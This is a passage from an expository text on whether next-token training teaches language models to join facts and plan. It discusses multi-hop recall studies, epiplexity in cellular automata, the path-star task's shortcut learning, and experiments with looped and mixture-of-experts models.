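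With reasoning off, open models join facts more reliably when the prompt supplies them than when they must be recalled from training. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models this way, with up to 2.8 trillion parameters, on questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" They counted only questions for which a model knew each separate fact. On questions that required joining two facts, the leading DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models were always right when the prompt supplied the facts, even when the names were invented and 16 irrelevant chains of facts were mixed in. When they had to recall the same kinds of facts from training, they were right only 37% to 64% of the time. When they had to join four facts from memory, none scored above 12%.

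Longer chains were difficult even when the prompt contained the facts. Kimi followed 99% of three-hop chains but only 58% of five-hop chains and 29% of six-hop chains. On random networks of 50 to 60 points, the three models could almost always name a direct neighbor of a given point, but they named a point exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. Finding a point two steps away is harder than following a chain because the model has to consider several branches at once and rule out points that are also direct neighbors.

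These results show progress over Allen-Zhu's, since the big models solve two-hop problems in the prompt perfectly while the small ones barely beat guessing. But most of the big models received further training after learning to predict text, which may explain some of the improvement.

### Whether next-token training teaches the join

Several experiments with invented facts suggest that predicting text is a poor way to learn to join facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on such facts. The models learned each fact and could join two of them in a chain of thought, but without one they did no better than chance. They could, however, join an invented fact to one they knew from their original training, even without a chain of thought. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports that models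 of every size tested did no better than chance at joining two facts about a held-out group of invented people, even though they knew the separate facts almost perfectly.

Llama 3 and GPT-4o were trained on their invented facts after they had done most of their learning, which may have made the facts harder to combine. But for the models that failed on invented people, the facts about those people were in the original training data. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* attributes the failure to what that data contained, not to the size of the models. A well-known fact appears thousands of times in ordinary text, in many different sentences, including some that use it as the second step of a longer thought, while an invented fact may only ever appear on its own.

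The most direct evidence comes from *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026). Earlier laboratory studies of two-hop questions had mostly trained models to predict only the answer, whereas a language model has to predict every token. Zhang and Chen built an artificial collection of text to test whether this difference matters. A standard transformer and two looped ones answered almost none of the questions whose middle term had not appeared in any two-hop training example.

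Zhang and Chen then designed new looped models, called Baton, that pass the middle term from the first loop to the second as a token, much as a chain of thought does but without writing it out. When trained to predict only the answers, two of the three versions got almost all of the questions right. When trained to predict every token, the models at first improved and then got worse, although they could still recall both facts. Overfitting to the training text was only part of the reason, because when Zhang and Chen removed its effects from the training signal, accuracy reached a higher peak but still declined afterwards.

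So a network that can compose facts may lose that ability as it gets better at predicting text. The experiment used small models and artificial text, and the success of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-6 Astra shows that large models acquire the skill somehow. But the result fits what we know about how people write. An author who needs two facts usually states both, as in "Steven Spielberg, who directed *Jaws*, was born in 1946". Because the sentence names Spielberg, a model can predict the year by recalling a single fact. It only needs to combine the two facts itself when the author leaves out the name that links them.

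The incentive is weaker still for a connection that no author has made. No sentence written before 1986 depended on the connection between fish oil and Raynaud's, so a model trained on that text would not have lowered its loss by noticing it. By contrast, the law governing planetary motion affected every position in Brahe's journal, whether or not anyone knew the law. A model can learn to connect facts only from connections that people have already written down, and must then apply the skill to new pairs. Abreu and colleagues found that this skill does transfer, but to a limited extent.

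### Choosing which facts to join

All of these experiments also supplied a question that specified which two facts to join, such as which award the screenwriter of a certain film received. By contrast, nobody had asked Swanson whether fish oil helps with Raynaud's.

Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, searched the records of 12.9 million medical papers for 112,805 genes, diseases, drugs and other terms. About 10.9 million of the roughly 6.4 billion possible pairs of terms appeared together in at least one record. Most of the remaining pairs were linked by a third term that appeared with both, because words like "blood" appear alongside almost everything. Wren concluded that possible connections are easy to find and that the difficulty is in telling which are worth examining.

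Neil Smalheiser, who developed search software with Swanson, draws the same conclusion in an essay for the OECD. Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues add that the more surprising a connection is, the less likely it is to be true. For example, if one steroid helps patients with COVID-19, similar steroids probably do too, but a specialist could guess that without a computer. By their count, the main research groups in the field had published only about 25 specific hypotheses since Swanson's first. The same difficulty may help explain why critics could complain for years that models trained on almost everything written had made no discoveries.

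Combining facts mostly takes breadth rather than deep reasoning, because a person who is given the facts can usually work out the answer. Anyone who knows who wrote a screenplay and which award that person won can name the award, and with a pencil can follow a chain of six such facts as easily as two. Most of the models above did worse in a single forward pass. They often failed to answer even when they knew both facts, so they did not get the full benefit of their own breadth. No person has the patience to sort through billions of possible connections, but a specialist could judge each one, so a model that sorted through them all would still have only breadth, on a scale that no human could match.

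Joining some facts requires deep reasoning, as it did for Newton's law of gravitation. Kepler had published his laws of planetary motion by 1619, and Galileo published his account of falling bodies in 1638. Astronomers could read both for almost fifty years before Newton became the first to show, in 1687, that a single force explained the two. A model trained only on text from before that year would have needed to do more than recall both results to reach Newton's law.

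## Two artificial worlds: learning more than the source, and learning less

Newton's law was an idea that no earlier author had. Researchers can't easily tell from human text whether training produces such ideas, because nobody can write down the process that produced the text. In an artificial world, they choose the process themselves and can compare it with what a model learns.

### The Game of Life

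The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life runs on an endless grid of cells, each either alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Certain objects keep appearing on the grid even though they aren't part of the rule. Blocks never change, blinkers flip back and forth, and gliders, which are groups of five live cells, travel diagonally.

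Suppose a model sees one board and has to predict the board 400 steps later. On the classical view, the rule is all it has to learn. Loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match those of the process that made the data, so no model can do better than the true process. The same reasoning showed that an exact copy of several chess players cannot beat the best of them. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that it also seems to show that a model trained on human text cannot surpass human intelligence.

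But this view assumes that the predictor has enough computation to run the process. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so after 400 steps it is 100 cells further along. A predictor that has learned this can place the glider with one calculation, while one that has learned only the rule has to update the board 400 times. A network that applied the rule once per layer would run out of layers long before the end. It therefore benefits from learning what gliders look like, how fast they travel and what happens when they collide, but only because its computation is limited.

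Chess is similar. Its rules fit into a few hundred bytes, as Finzi and colleagues note, and a short program could play perfectly by searching every possible continuation to the end of the game. No computer could finish that search, so AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess from the rules alone, instead uses a network with tens of millions of parameters.

### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

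To measure how much a predictor with limited computation can learn from data, Finzi and colleagues consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data *X* within a time limit *T*. For each program *P*, they add its length in bits, |*P*|, to its expected loss on all the data. The best program is the one with the smallest total:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\left\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

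They then give each part of that total a name:

$$S_T(X) = |P^*| \qquad\qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P^*(X)}\right]$$

The epiplexity *S*_T is the length of the best program, which measures how much structure a predictor can use in the time it has. The time-bounded entropy *H*_T is the remaining loss, which comes from the part of the data that looks random to that predictor.

An example with invented numbers shows how epiplexity depends on the time limit. Suppose the data are many pairs of Game of Life boards, 400 steps apart, and the time limit is too short to run the rule 400 times. A 1,000-bit program that encodes only how crowded boards tend to be leaves a loss of 500,000 bits. A 20,000-bit program that includes a catalog of gliders and other objects leaves a loss of 300,000 bits. The second program has the smaller total of length plus loss, 320,000 bits against 501,000,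 so the epiplexity is its length, 20,000 bits. If the limit is raised enough to allow those 400 steps, a 1,000-bit program predicts every later board exactly, and the epiplexity falls to 1,000 bits.

Data can be hard to predict and still have little epiplexity. Coin flips have almost none, because no program does better than a very short one that gives every sequence the same probability. The output of a good cryptographic random number generator also has almost none, because no fast program can predict it without the key, even though a short program produced it.

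Finzi and colleagues demonstrated the difference with a simpler relative of the Game of Life. It has a single row of cells, and each cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbors, so there are 256 possible rules. They trained transformers to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. They estimated epiplexity from the training runs, since a model whose loss keeps falling for a long time must be learning structure from the data.

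Under rule 15, which produces repeating patterns, the models soon predicted almost perfectly and had little to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so the data had high entropy but no measurable epiplexity. Rule 54 is as short as the other two, but it produces both disorder and recurring objects, and the loss fell slowly and kept falling as computation increased.

This limits the argument from Brahe's journal. Predicting a record that its writer could not predict rewards deep reasoning only if the record contains structure that the model can find with the computation it has. Human text contains some of this structure. When Finzi and colleagues compared web text, chess games and small images, the web text had the highest epiplexity, but even there it made up only a tiny fraction of the total information. The rest was effectively random for the models.

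### Inferring what the source left out

A predictor may also have to infer things that the writer chose. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from Sutskever, in which a murder mystery reveals the criminal's name at the end. A model that predicts the name must have worked it out from the clues, whereas the writer may have picked the murderer first and planted the clues afterwards.

They built two small versions of this situation. In one, they took a random row of 32 cells and ran rule 30 for four steps. The model received the starting row with up to five cells missing and had to predict the final row one cell at a time. Making this data only requires running the rule and deleting some cells, but predicting it requires inference, because the first cells of the final row contain clues about the missing starting cells.

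With three cells missing, there are 2³ = 8 possible starting rows. A perfect predictor therefore loses 3 bits in total, and once it has identified the right row, it loses nothing more. The models reached this minimum. The computation they needed grew exponentially with the number of missing cells, as we would expect if they were testing every possibility.

The other version used random sequences built from eight symbols. A table gave the probability of each symbol following each of the others, and the researchers withheld the part of the table for some symbols. The models learned to read off the probabilities they were given and to estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far. Their loss matched the theoretical minimum for a predictor that does both. The program that generated the sequences had the whole table and never estimated anything, so the models had learned a method their source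 did not use. Finzi and colleagues suspect there is no fixed limit on how much longer the best predictor can be than the program that made the data.

### Abstractions in place of computation

Finzi and colleagues tested whether a shortage of computation makes models learn more. They trained transformers of many sizes to predict a row 64 steps ahead under rule 54. Some models had to give the final row immediately, while others wrote out the row after every four steps, similar to a chain of thought.

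With little computation, the models that answered immediately did better, and their estimated epiplexity rose with more computation. Past a certain point, the models that wrote out the steps suddenly predicted better for their length, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. This is probably because these models could apply the rule over and over, while the others had needed a growing collection of facts about gliders and collisions. Writing out only two, four or eight rows gave no advantage over answering immediately.

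The evidence that the models learned about gliders is indirect, since it comes from the estimated length of the program, not from finding gliders inside the network. Finzi and colleagues also have not proved that the Game of Life itself meets their formal definition of emergence, though they think it does. They expect that models of natural data will almost always learn more structure with more computation, because no one has enough computing power to simulate the physics behind a newspaper.

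These experiments show that a model can contain things that were not in its source, but they are weaker evidence of deep reasoning. A model that has learned about gliders still predicts no better than someone who applies the rule step by step, and people discovered gliders by watching the boards. An abstraction that saves computation may also be shallower than the law it replaces, as with the orbit model that predicted planets almost perfectly without Newton's law.

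### A path with one difficult step

In the second artificial world, models learn less than the loss rewards. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a task designed to require planning but otherwise be as easy as possible. Several separate paths lead away from a central starting point, and every point has a random number. The prompt lists every connection between neighboring points in random order, then gives the start and the goal, which is the last point on one of the paths. The model has to write out the path from start to goal.

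In a version with five paths, each with five points including the start, the correct answer might be 10, 44, 7, 81, 52. Five points are connected to 10, and choosing the right one is the only difficult step. The easy way to choose is to work backwards from 52. The only connection leading to 52 comes from 81, the only one leading to 81 comes from 7, and the only one leading to 7 comes from 44, so three lookups show that the first step is 44.

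In training, however, the model has all the earlier correct points as input when it predicts the next one. Once it has 44, it only has to find the connection that starts with 44 and copy the number at the other end. The same shortcut works for every later point. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

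A model that uses the shortcut and guesses the first step loses log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, on that step and nothing on the others. This averages 0.46 bits per token over the five-token answer. Learning the three lookups would eliminate this loss, saving more than ten times the 0.04 bits per token that specialist knowledge saved in the first section's example, so the reward is not too small to matter.

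Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 examples. One was GPT-2 large, which had already been trained on web text. The other two, a small transformer and a network of a different design called Mamba, started from scratch. All three fitted the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs they did no better than guessing. They were right 19% to 20% of the time with five paths and about half the time with two.

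To confirm that the models were using the shortcut, the researchers replaced the correct first step with a random one. The models almost always followed the new path to its end, even when it led away from the goal.

On the path task, the error comes at the first step. Given the correct first step, a model could finish even a 40-point path with very high accuracy. This failure differs from the one described in a more common objection to next-token prediction, that small errors build up. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer will contain an error about 87% of the time.

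### Why the reward is hard to reach

After the model learns the shortcut, it can learn more only from the first step. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this is too little to learn from, because three lookups help only if all of them are right. If the network could perform ten different operations at each of the three stages, there would be 10³ = 1,000 combinations, and 999 of them would do no better than guessing. Training makes small changes that each reduce the loss a little, and no such change exists here.

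When GPT-2 large was trained to predict the first step alone, with the rest of the path removed, it was right 18.9% of the time. So the first step is hard to learn by itself. The shortcut doesn't actively interfere with learning it, but removes the help that the other points could have given.

Gliders may be easier to learn because partial knowledge already improves prediction. A model that recognizes only gliders predicts slightly better than one that recognizes nothing, and it improves again when it learns about blinkers and then about collisions. Similarly, in planetary records, a circle predicts the position of Mars fairly well and an ellipse predicts it better. On the path task, however, a model that has learned two of the three lookups predicts no better than one that has learned none. In principle, the full solution lowers the loss by the same amount whether it is learned in steps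 or all at once, but training is much more likely to find it when each step lowers the loss.

### Cures for the failure

Bachmann and Nagarajan found two ways to make the task learnable. One was to have the model write the path backwards, from the goal to the start, so that every step became a simple lookup. The other was to keep the usual order but replace the earlier points with a dummy symbol during training, so that the model had to predict the whole path from the prompt. The table gives the share of correct paths on the five-path graph.

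| Training | GPT-2 large | Small transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.4% | 19.1% | 20.2% |
| Path written backwards | 99.6% | 100% | 99.1% |
| Earlier points hidden | 99.0% | 0% | 0% |

Writing the path backwards worked for every model, but someone had to know that this was the right order. Hiding the earlier points required no such knowledge, and GPT-2 large then learned the points nearest the goal first and worked back from there, though nothing in the training specified that order. Models trained from scratch could not even fit the training examples with the earlier points hidden.

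Many later fixes also make a model predict more than the next token. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports that training a model to fill in tokens missing from anywhere in the text works reliably. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in blanks in varying orders, came close to perfect accuracy on the five-path graph. But these models got a dependable training signal only from filling in the path backwards from the goal.

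Training models to predict several tokens ahead has had mixed results. According to *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), training a transformer to predict two tokens at a time leads it to trace the path backwards, including on graphs with five paths. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), models that predicted four tokens at a time failed on a five-path graph, and only a model trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved it perfectly. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that several objectives of this type made models noticeably worse at ordinary next-token prediction.

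Another approach gives the model more computation before it outputs a token. In *Thinking into the Future* (2026), the model takes several hidden steps at selected points. Each step is trained to anticipate a later token, and the model can use these steps to revise its next prediction. This worked better than predicting all the later tokens at once.

### How far the failure extends

The strongest criticism came from Arvid Frydenlund of the University of Toronto, who repeated the experiment in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (2024). He got the same failure in all 11 attempts at each number of paths from two to five. But when he kept each path's connections together in the prompt and put the question first, all 11 attempts succeeded. This version needs much less planning, because the model can find the first step by counting back a fixed number of places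 from the goal. Still, the result shows that shuffling the connections caused much of the difficulty. He also proved that a standard transformer could in principle solve the shuffled version, so the obstacle was learning the solution, not representing it.

Five months later, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) showed that ordinary transformers could learn the shuffled version while still predicting one token at a time, if some of the earlier points were hidden or replaced during training. If 44 and 7 are hidden, the model has to find 81 by looking back once from the goal. If only 44 is hidden, it may have to look back twice to find 7. The model learns the lookups it needs for the first step from these easier problems, and each lookup it learns lowers the loss separately. Frydenlund concluded that the broader claim about next-token prediction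 was "unfounded, or at least extremely limited".

His result refutes the claim that predicting one token at a time can never teach this kind of planning. It gives less reason for confidence about ordinary training, in which a model sees every earlier word and nothing forces it to solve the easier problems. His method also worked less well as the graphs grew. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) still treats the original task as a standard example of next-token prediction failing, because a transformer can learn the same solution after a small change to the objective.

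Ordinary text may provide the easier problems anyway. A large amount of it contains many passages that require one lookup, some that require two and a few that require three. This could help explain why the large Kimi model in the previous section followed 99% of three-step chains in its prompt without writing anything down. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that a model may solve their task if it has already seen similar problems worked out step by step. They did not test very large models, and they say it is unclear whether the failure occurs with ordinary text.

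### Days of drafting and one forward pass

Human text is especially likely to contain steps that a reader can't easily reconstruct, because people rarely think in the order they write. In 457 + 545 = 1002, for example, the first digit of the answer depends on carrying from the columns to its right, so people work it out last but write it first. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained small transformers on sums of three-digit numbers. The models needed the fewest examples when the answer was written backwards, more when its earlier digits were hidden during training, and the most with ordinary training.

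Reordering a text can raise a model's loss while teaching it more. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games with the final position written either before or after the moves. Models that saw the position first had to infer how the game could have led to it, and their loss was higher. But after equal further training, they were much better than the other models at judging which side was winning, and just as good at chess puzzles.

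With longer texts, the author and the model also differ in how much time they can give each word. Suppose a detective novel has 100,000 tokens and took 1,000 hours to write. That is an average of 36 seconds per token, but the author may have spent a week deciding who the murderer was and almost no time on most uses of "the". A model uses one forward pass to predict the murderer's name and one to predict each "the".

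The model is slightly less limited than this suggests, because the final pass can use what the passes over earlier chapters computed, including thousands of clues collected in parallel. The number of layers still limits how long a chain of deductions the model can complete without writing any of them down, although, as Frydenlund points out, a chain of lookups like those on the path task can take fewer layers than it has steps. If there are eight suspects, guessing evenly gives a loss of 3 bits. A model that has learned how detective novels usually end might narrow the choice to two suspects and reduce the loss to 1 bit, without making any of the detective's deductions. This knowledge of the genre would help it predict the plot in the same way that knowing about gliders helps it predict the Game of Life.

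Planning a plot is harder to learn than predicting how one ends. Bachmann and Nagarajan imagine a story in which Alex and Bob share an enemy, an evil king. Bob betrays Alex but is later revealed as a double agent who failed on purpose. The author had to invent this secret before writing the betrayal. A model in training sees the betrayal first, so it can learn to predict the explanation from the events before it, but the betrayal itself looks arbitrary. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model trained on any number of such stories would write random twists and then contrive explanations for them. They have not tested this, and current chatbots are not a clean test because they have had further training and can plan in writing.

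If the conjecture is right, showing the model the author's planning before the story would fix the problem, as writing the path backwards did for the graph. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest training on such written-out reasoning, but they don't know how to obtain it for fiction, where the published text seldom includes the plan.

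## Models with equal loss and unequal reasoning

Models failed at the path task even though solving it would have lowered their loss a good deal. In ordinary text, the loss combines the reward for reasoning with thousands of others. Suppose that in 1,000 tokens of text, 10 depend on a specialist fact and 10 depend on a short chain of reasoning, and that predicting any of these 20 correctly saves 4 bits. A model that has learned only the facts and a model that has learned only the reasoning each save 40 bits, an average of 0.04 bits per token, so their loss is the same.

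Researchers have measured how far this happens in practice by giving models either more computation or more storage and comparing their loss with their scores on different tests. The reasoning tests are mostly school mathematics and simple puzzles, so a good score isn't evidence of deep reasoning. But a model that can't reason through several easy steps is unlikely to reason deeply.

### Using the same layers twice

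A looped transformer passes its internal values through the same layers more than once, so it gets extra computation without extra parameters. A 12-layer model that uses its layers twice takes as many sequential steps as a 24-layer model but has about half the parameters.

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) used looping to separate the effects of computation and size. It compared each looped model with two ordinary ones, one with the same number of parameters and one with the same amount of computation. In a simple test, the models added 32 three-digit numbers without writing any steps. A 12-layer model got every sum right, a one-layer model got none right, and a single layer looped 12 times got 99.6% right.

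The researchers then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of varied text. The largest had 24 layers and a billion parameters. They measured fact recall with trivia-like questions and reasoning with mathematical word problems. They also used tests called reasoning primitives, which need almost no knowledge. For example, given a=1, b=2, c=a and d=b, the model has to give the value of d. The table shows the models' perplexity and their average scores in percent.

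| Model | Perplexity | Fact recall | Word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, used six times | 8.79 | 6.7 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
| 12 layers, used once | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, used twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 24 layers, used once | 7.40 | 11.2 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 24 layers that resemble a loop | 7.38 | 12.5 | 36.4 | 57.2 |

Using the 12 layers twice raised the score on word problems by 7.6 points but fact recall by only 1.1. The looped model solved more word problems than the 24-layer model, despite its higher loss (2.98 bits per token, compared with 2.89). The four-layer model had the highest loss in the table and recalled the fewest facts, but it was nearly the best at the reasoning primitives. These five models rank in the same order by loss as by fact recall, but their loss is a poor guide to how well they reason.

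The pattern held for looped models with 4, 6, 8 and 12 layers. Looping closed between 37% and 58% of the gap in fact recall between the small model and the 24-layer one, and at least 77% of the gap on word problems. On reasoning primitives, the looped models always scored higher than the 24-layer model.

### The same loss with different scores

Most of these models differ in loss as well as in design. To compare them at equal loss, Saunshi and colleagues tested each model repeatedly during training and plotted its scores against its loss at that point. At the same loss, looped and ordinary models recalled about the same number of facts, but the looped models were better at word problems and at answering questions about a passage in the prompt.

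The last row of the table gives a cleaner comparison, because this model had as many parameters as the ordinary one, used as much computation per token and was trained on the same text. It also has 24 separate layers, but a penalty during training made each block of four layers grow similar to the next, so it ended up close to a four-layer loop that runs six times. Its loss was only 0.004 bits per token lower than the ordinary model's, but it solved 36.4% of the word problems, compared with 29.3% for the ordinary model.

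Models with such a small difference in loss can still differ in ability. If one token in a hundred depended on reasoning, a model that saved 0.4 bits on each of those tokens would lower its average loss by only 0.004 bits. Some of the difference in scores may be noise, though. A weaker version of the same penalty raised the score on word problems to 31.6% but lowered the score on reasoning primitives from 47.5% to 42.5%. Saunshi and colleagues consider it an open question why loops favor reasoning.

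### What loops add

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, used artificial tasks to look for the cause. They trained models with 1 million to 40 million parameters to memorize biographies of invented people, with randomly chosen details such as birth date, university and employer. From each model's loss on these details, they calculated how much information it had stored. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter, with or without loops. A model with 40 million parameters could therefore hold about 80 million bits, and running its layers four times did not increase that amount.

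Loops did help models combine what they knew. In another task, models had to find the remainder when a long expression of nested sums and products was divided by 23, without writing any steps. On expressions with 24 operations, a two-layer model was right 7.5% of the time. The same two layers, run six times, were right 78% of the time. An ordinary model with 12 separate layers, which used the same amount of computation, was right only 34.8% of the time. Looped models also needed fewer examples to learn three-hop questions about invented people.

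Zhu and colleagues suspect that a looped model learns such tasks faster because it has to learn each operation only once. An ordinary model has to learn the same operation separately in every layer that might use it.

They also proved that a looped model can sometimes finish a chain of reasoning in fewer passes than the chain has steps. For example, to find which points in a network are connected, the model can use each pass to join every pair of known paths that meet. This doubles the length of path it can find with each pass, so a 16-step connection takes about four passes. However, the proof allows every part of the input to use information from every other part, whereas a token in a language model can use information only from the tokens before it.

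Finally, Zhu and colleagues trained two much larger looped models, called Ouro, on 7.7 trillion tokens. The 2.6-billion-parameter version scored 90.9% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 62.3% for the open model Qwen3 8B, which has three times as many parameters. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Ouro scored slightly lower, at 74.6% against 76.6%. The two models learned from different text, and the last stage of Ouro's base training included many questions with written-out reasoning, so we can't tell how much of the advantage in mathematics came from looping. The researchers trained the Ouro models with four passes, and the models did slightly worse on most tests when run with extra passes, up to eight.

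*From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes a model that uses loops to refine a set of hidden intermediate steps together, instead of producing them one after another.

### Adding memory without adding computation

Mixture-of-experts models shift the balance the other way. Each layer contains many experts, which are separate blocks of parameters like those of Gururangan and colleagues, but here a small router is trained to choose a few of them for each token. A model that uses two of its 64 experts per layer for each token needs little more computation than a model with only two, but has far more parameters.

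In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) trained mixture-of-experts models to memorize phone books of random names and numbers. The largest phone book a model could memorize depended on its total number of parameters, even if it used only 2 of 64 experts for each token. One model used just 42 million parameters per token but did better than an ordinary model with ten times as many. In a second task, models had to find the shortest path between two points in a 50-point network. Extra experts hardly helped with this, and accuracy depended mainly on how many parameters the model used for each token.

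A phone book is easy to divide among experts. With 64 experts, the router can send each one about a 64th of the names, and each has to store only those. Finding a path is harder to divide because the model has to consider many connections together. Jelassi and colleagues proved a version of this for a one-layer model that has to tell whether two points share a neighbor. The layer condenses the connections between points into a fixed-length list of numbers, then passes the list to an expert. If the list is too short to hold the necessary connections, no expert can recover them, no matter how many experts there are.

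The same pattern appeared in models that Jelassi and colleagues trained on about 65 billion tokens of real text. A mixture-of-experts model did about as well on factual questions as an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters, but it did worse on mathematics and commonsense questions. Its accuracy also dropped more between mathematics problems from the training text and new ones, which suggests that it relied more on memorized solutions.

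When the researchers compared models with equal loss, the mixture-of-experts models recalled more facts than ordinary ones and reasoned about as well. Looped models had matched ordinary ones on facts and beaten them on reasoning. So models with equal loss can differ in knowledge or in reasoning. One can improve without the other getting worse, because much of the loss comes from word choice and sentence structure, which none of these tests measure.

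### Lower loss and worse arithmetic

Reasoning can even get worse while the loss improves. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained models with between 8 and 256 experts per layer on the same 125 billion tokens. Adding experts steadily lowered the loss on both training text and unseen text, and steadily improved the models' answers to trivia questions. But accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose at first and then fell as they added more. Scores on programming tests fell similarly in models that used many parameters per token.

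Computation per token seems to explain part of this. Among models with the same training loss, those that used more experts for each token solved more word problems. Scores on word problems also depended on the amount of training text per parameter, peaking at around 20 tokens per parameter, or about 6 billion total parameters for 125 billion tokens. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that in larger models each expert is trained on too little text to learn to reason well, although the extra experts still increase the capacity for storing facts.

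The decline remained when the researchers trained the models further with reinforcement learning, and when they had each model answer every problem 128 times and took the most common answer. The training text had included GSM8K's practice problems and many imitations of them, which the larger models might have memorized. The researchers removed this material and trained the models again, but the decline remained, though the pattern after reinforcement learning changed somewhat.

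### More parameters or more text

Developers of ordinary models have to make a similar choice. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the total computation is

$$C \approx 6pt$$

where *p* is the number of parameters and *t* the number of training tokens. With a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, a developer could train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one with 500 million parameters on 2 billion tokens.

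In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) looked for the best division between model size and training text at nine budgets, including this one, the smallest. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters. The best model for factual questions was larger than the one with the lowest overall loss and was trained on less text. The best model for programming, which the researchers used as a stand-in for reasoning, was smaller and was trained on more text.

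The training text contained about three times as much factual material as code, which might have caused the difference. Roberts and colleagues therefore varied both shares at the smallest budget. Increasing the share of code raised the best model size for programming, and increasing the share of factual material did the same for factual questions. But when the shares were equal, the best model for factual questions still had more parameters than the best model for programming. The researchers attribute this to facts being harder to compress than code. Knowing one person's birthday doesn't help a model predict another's, while a rule of a programming language applies to every program in that language. This agrees with the finding that a model can store only about 2 bits per parameter.

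The model size that gives the lowest loss is therefore a compromise between the two abilities, and it depends on which text developers use to measure loss. At the smallest budget, using a different text changed the best number of parameters by more than 30%.

### Worked solutions in the training text

The balance also depends on the training data. In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 150 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, mixing mathematical web pages with worked solutions, and measured its loss on solutions to GSM8K problems. The loss was 2.58 bits per token with web pages alone and 2.32 bits when worked solutions made up 20% of the text.

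When the training text consisted entirely of worked solutions, the loss on GSM8K rose to 10.8 bits, while the loss on the training text fell to about 0.3. The training text held only 277 million tokens, so the model had read it about 36 times and had probably memorized much of it. All these losses measure how well the model predicted a written solution, not whether it could solve the problem itself.

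Huang and colleagues ran an experiment with invented facts that suggests why a mixture works best. Every fact appeared on its own in the training text, but only some also appeared in worked chains of reasoning. The researchers then tested the models on chains that included at least one fact that had appeared only on its own. Models trained on both kinds of text did better than those trained only on separate facts or only on chains. A model can therefore learn how to join facts from some examples and apply the skill to facts it has only seen alone, as Abreu and colleagues had also found to a limited extent. For longer chains, the best mixture generally had a larger share of separate facts, which surprised the researchers. They attribute this to long chains using up more of the training budget, which makes it more important to cover the remaining facts separately.

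Worked solutions also helped more if they came early. Huang and colleagues kept the total number of solutions fixed but varied when they entered training. The loss on GSM8K was 2.52 bits when training included solutions from the start, 2.67 when they came only in the last 40% of training, and 3.48 when they came only in the last 20%. They cite another 2026 study, by Akter and colleagues, which found that adding reasoning examples at a later stage of training could not fully make up for leaving them out of the first stage.

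Even with the same training text, the choice of loss can affect how well a model reasons. In *Diversity or Precision?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered the usual loss to push models either to concentrate probability on the actual next token or to spread it more widely. All versions reached similar perplexity, but after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the models trained to concentrate probability generally reasoned best.

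### Whether the differences would last

The models trained in these experiments were small. None used more than about 8 billion parameters per token, and most were much smaller, while the largest open models now have over 2 trillion parameters in total. Larger models might have enough room for both facts and reasoning.

The two abilities are also hard to test separately, and the researchers disagree about which tests measure which. HellaSwag asks a model to choose the most plausible ending for a description of an everyday event. Nakamura and colleagues count it as a test of memory, but Jelassi and colleagues count it as one of reasoning. Roberts and colleagues use SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, to measure knowledge, while Saunshi and colleagues put a later version of it among the tasks that need more reasoning. Tests built from phone books and nested sums avoid this problem,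 but they are very unlike ordinary text.

A more basic objection is that the differences must disappear if the loss gets low enough. Let *ε* be the number of bits per token by which a model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. Suppose that a share *s* of all tokens depends on some kind of reasoning, and that on those tokens the model loses an average of *d* bits more than necessary. A model can't do better than the minimum on the remaining tokens to make up for this, so *sd* can be no larger than *ε*, and

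$$d \le \frac{\varepsilon}{s}$$

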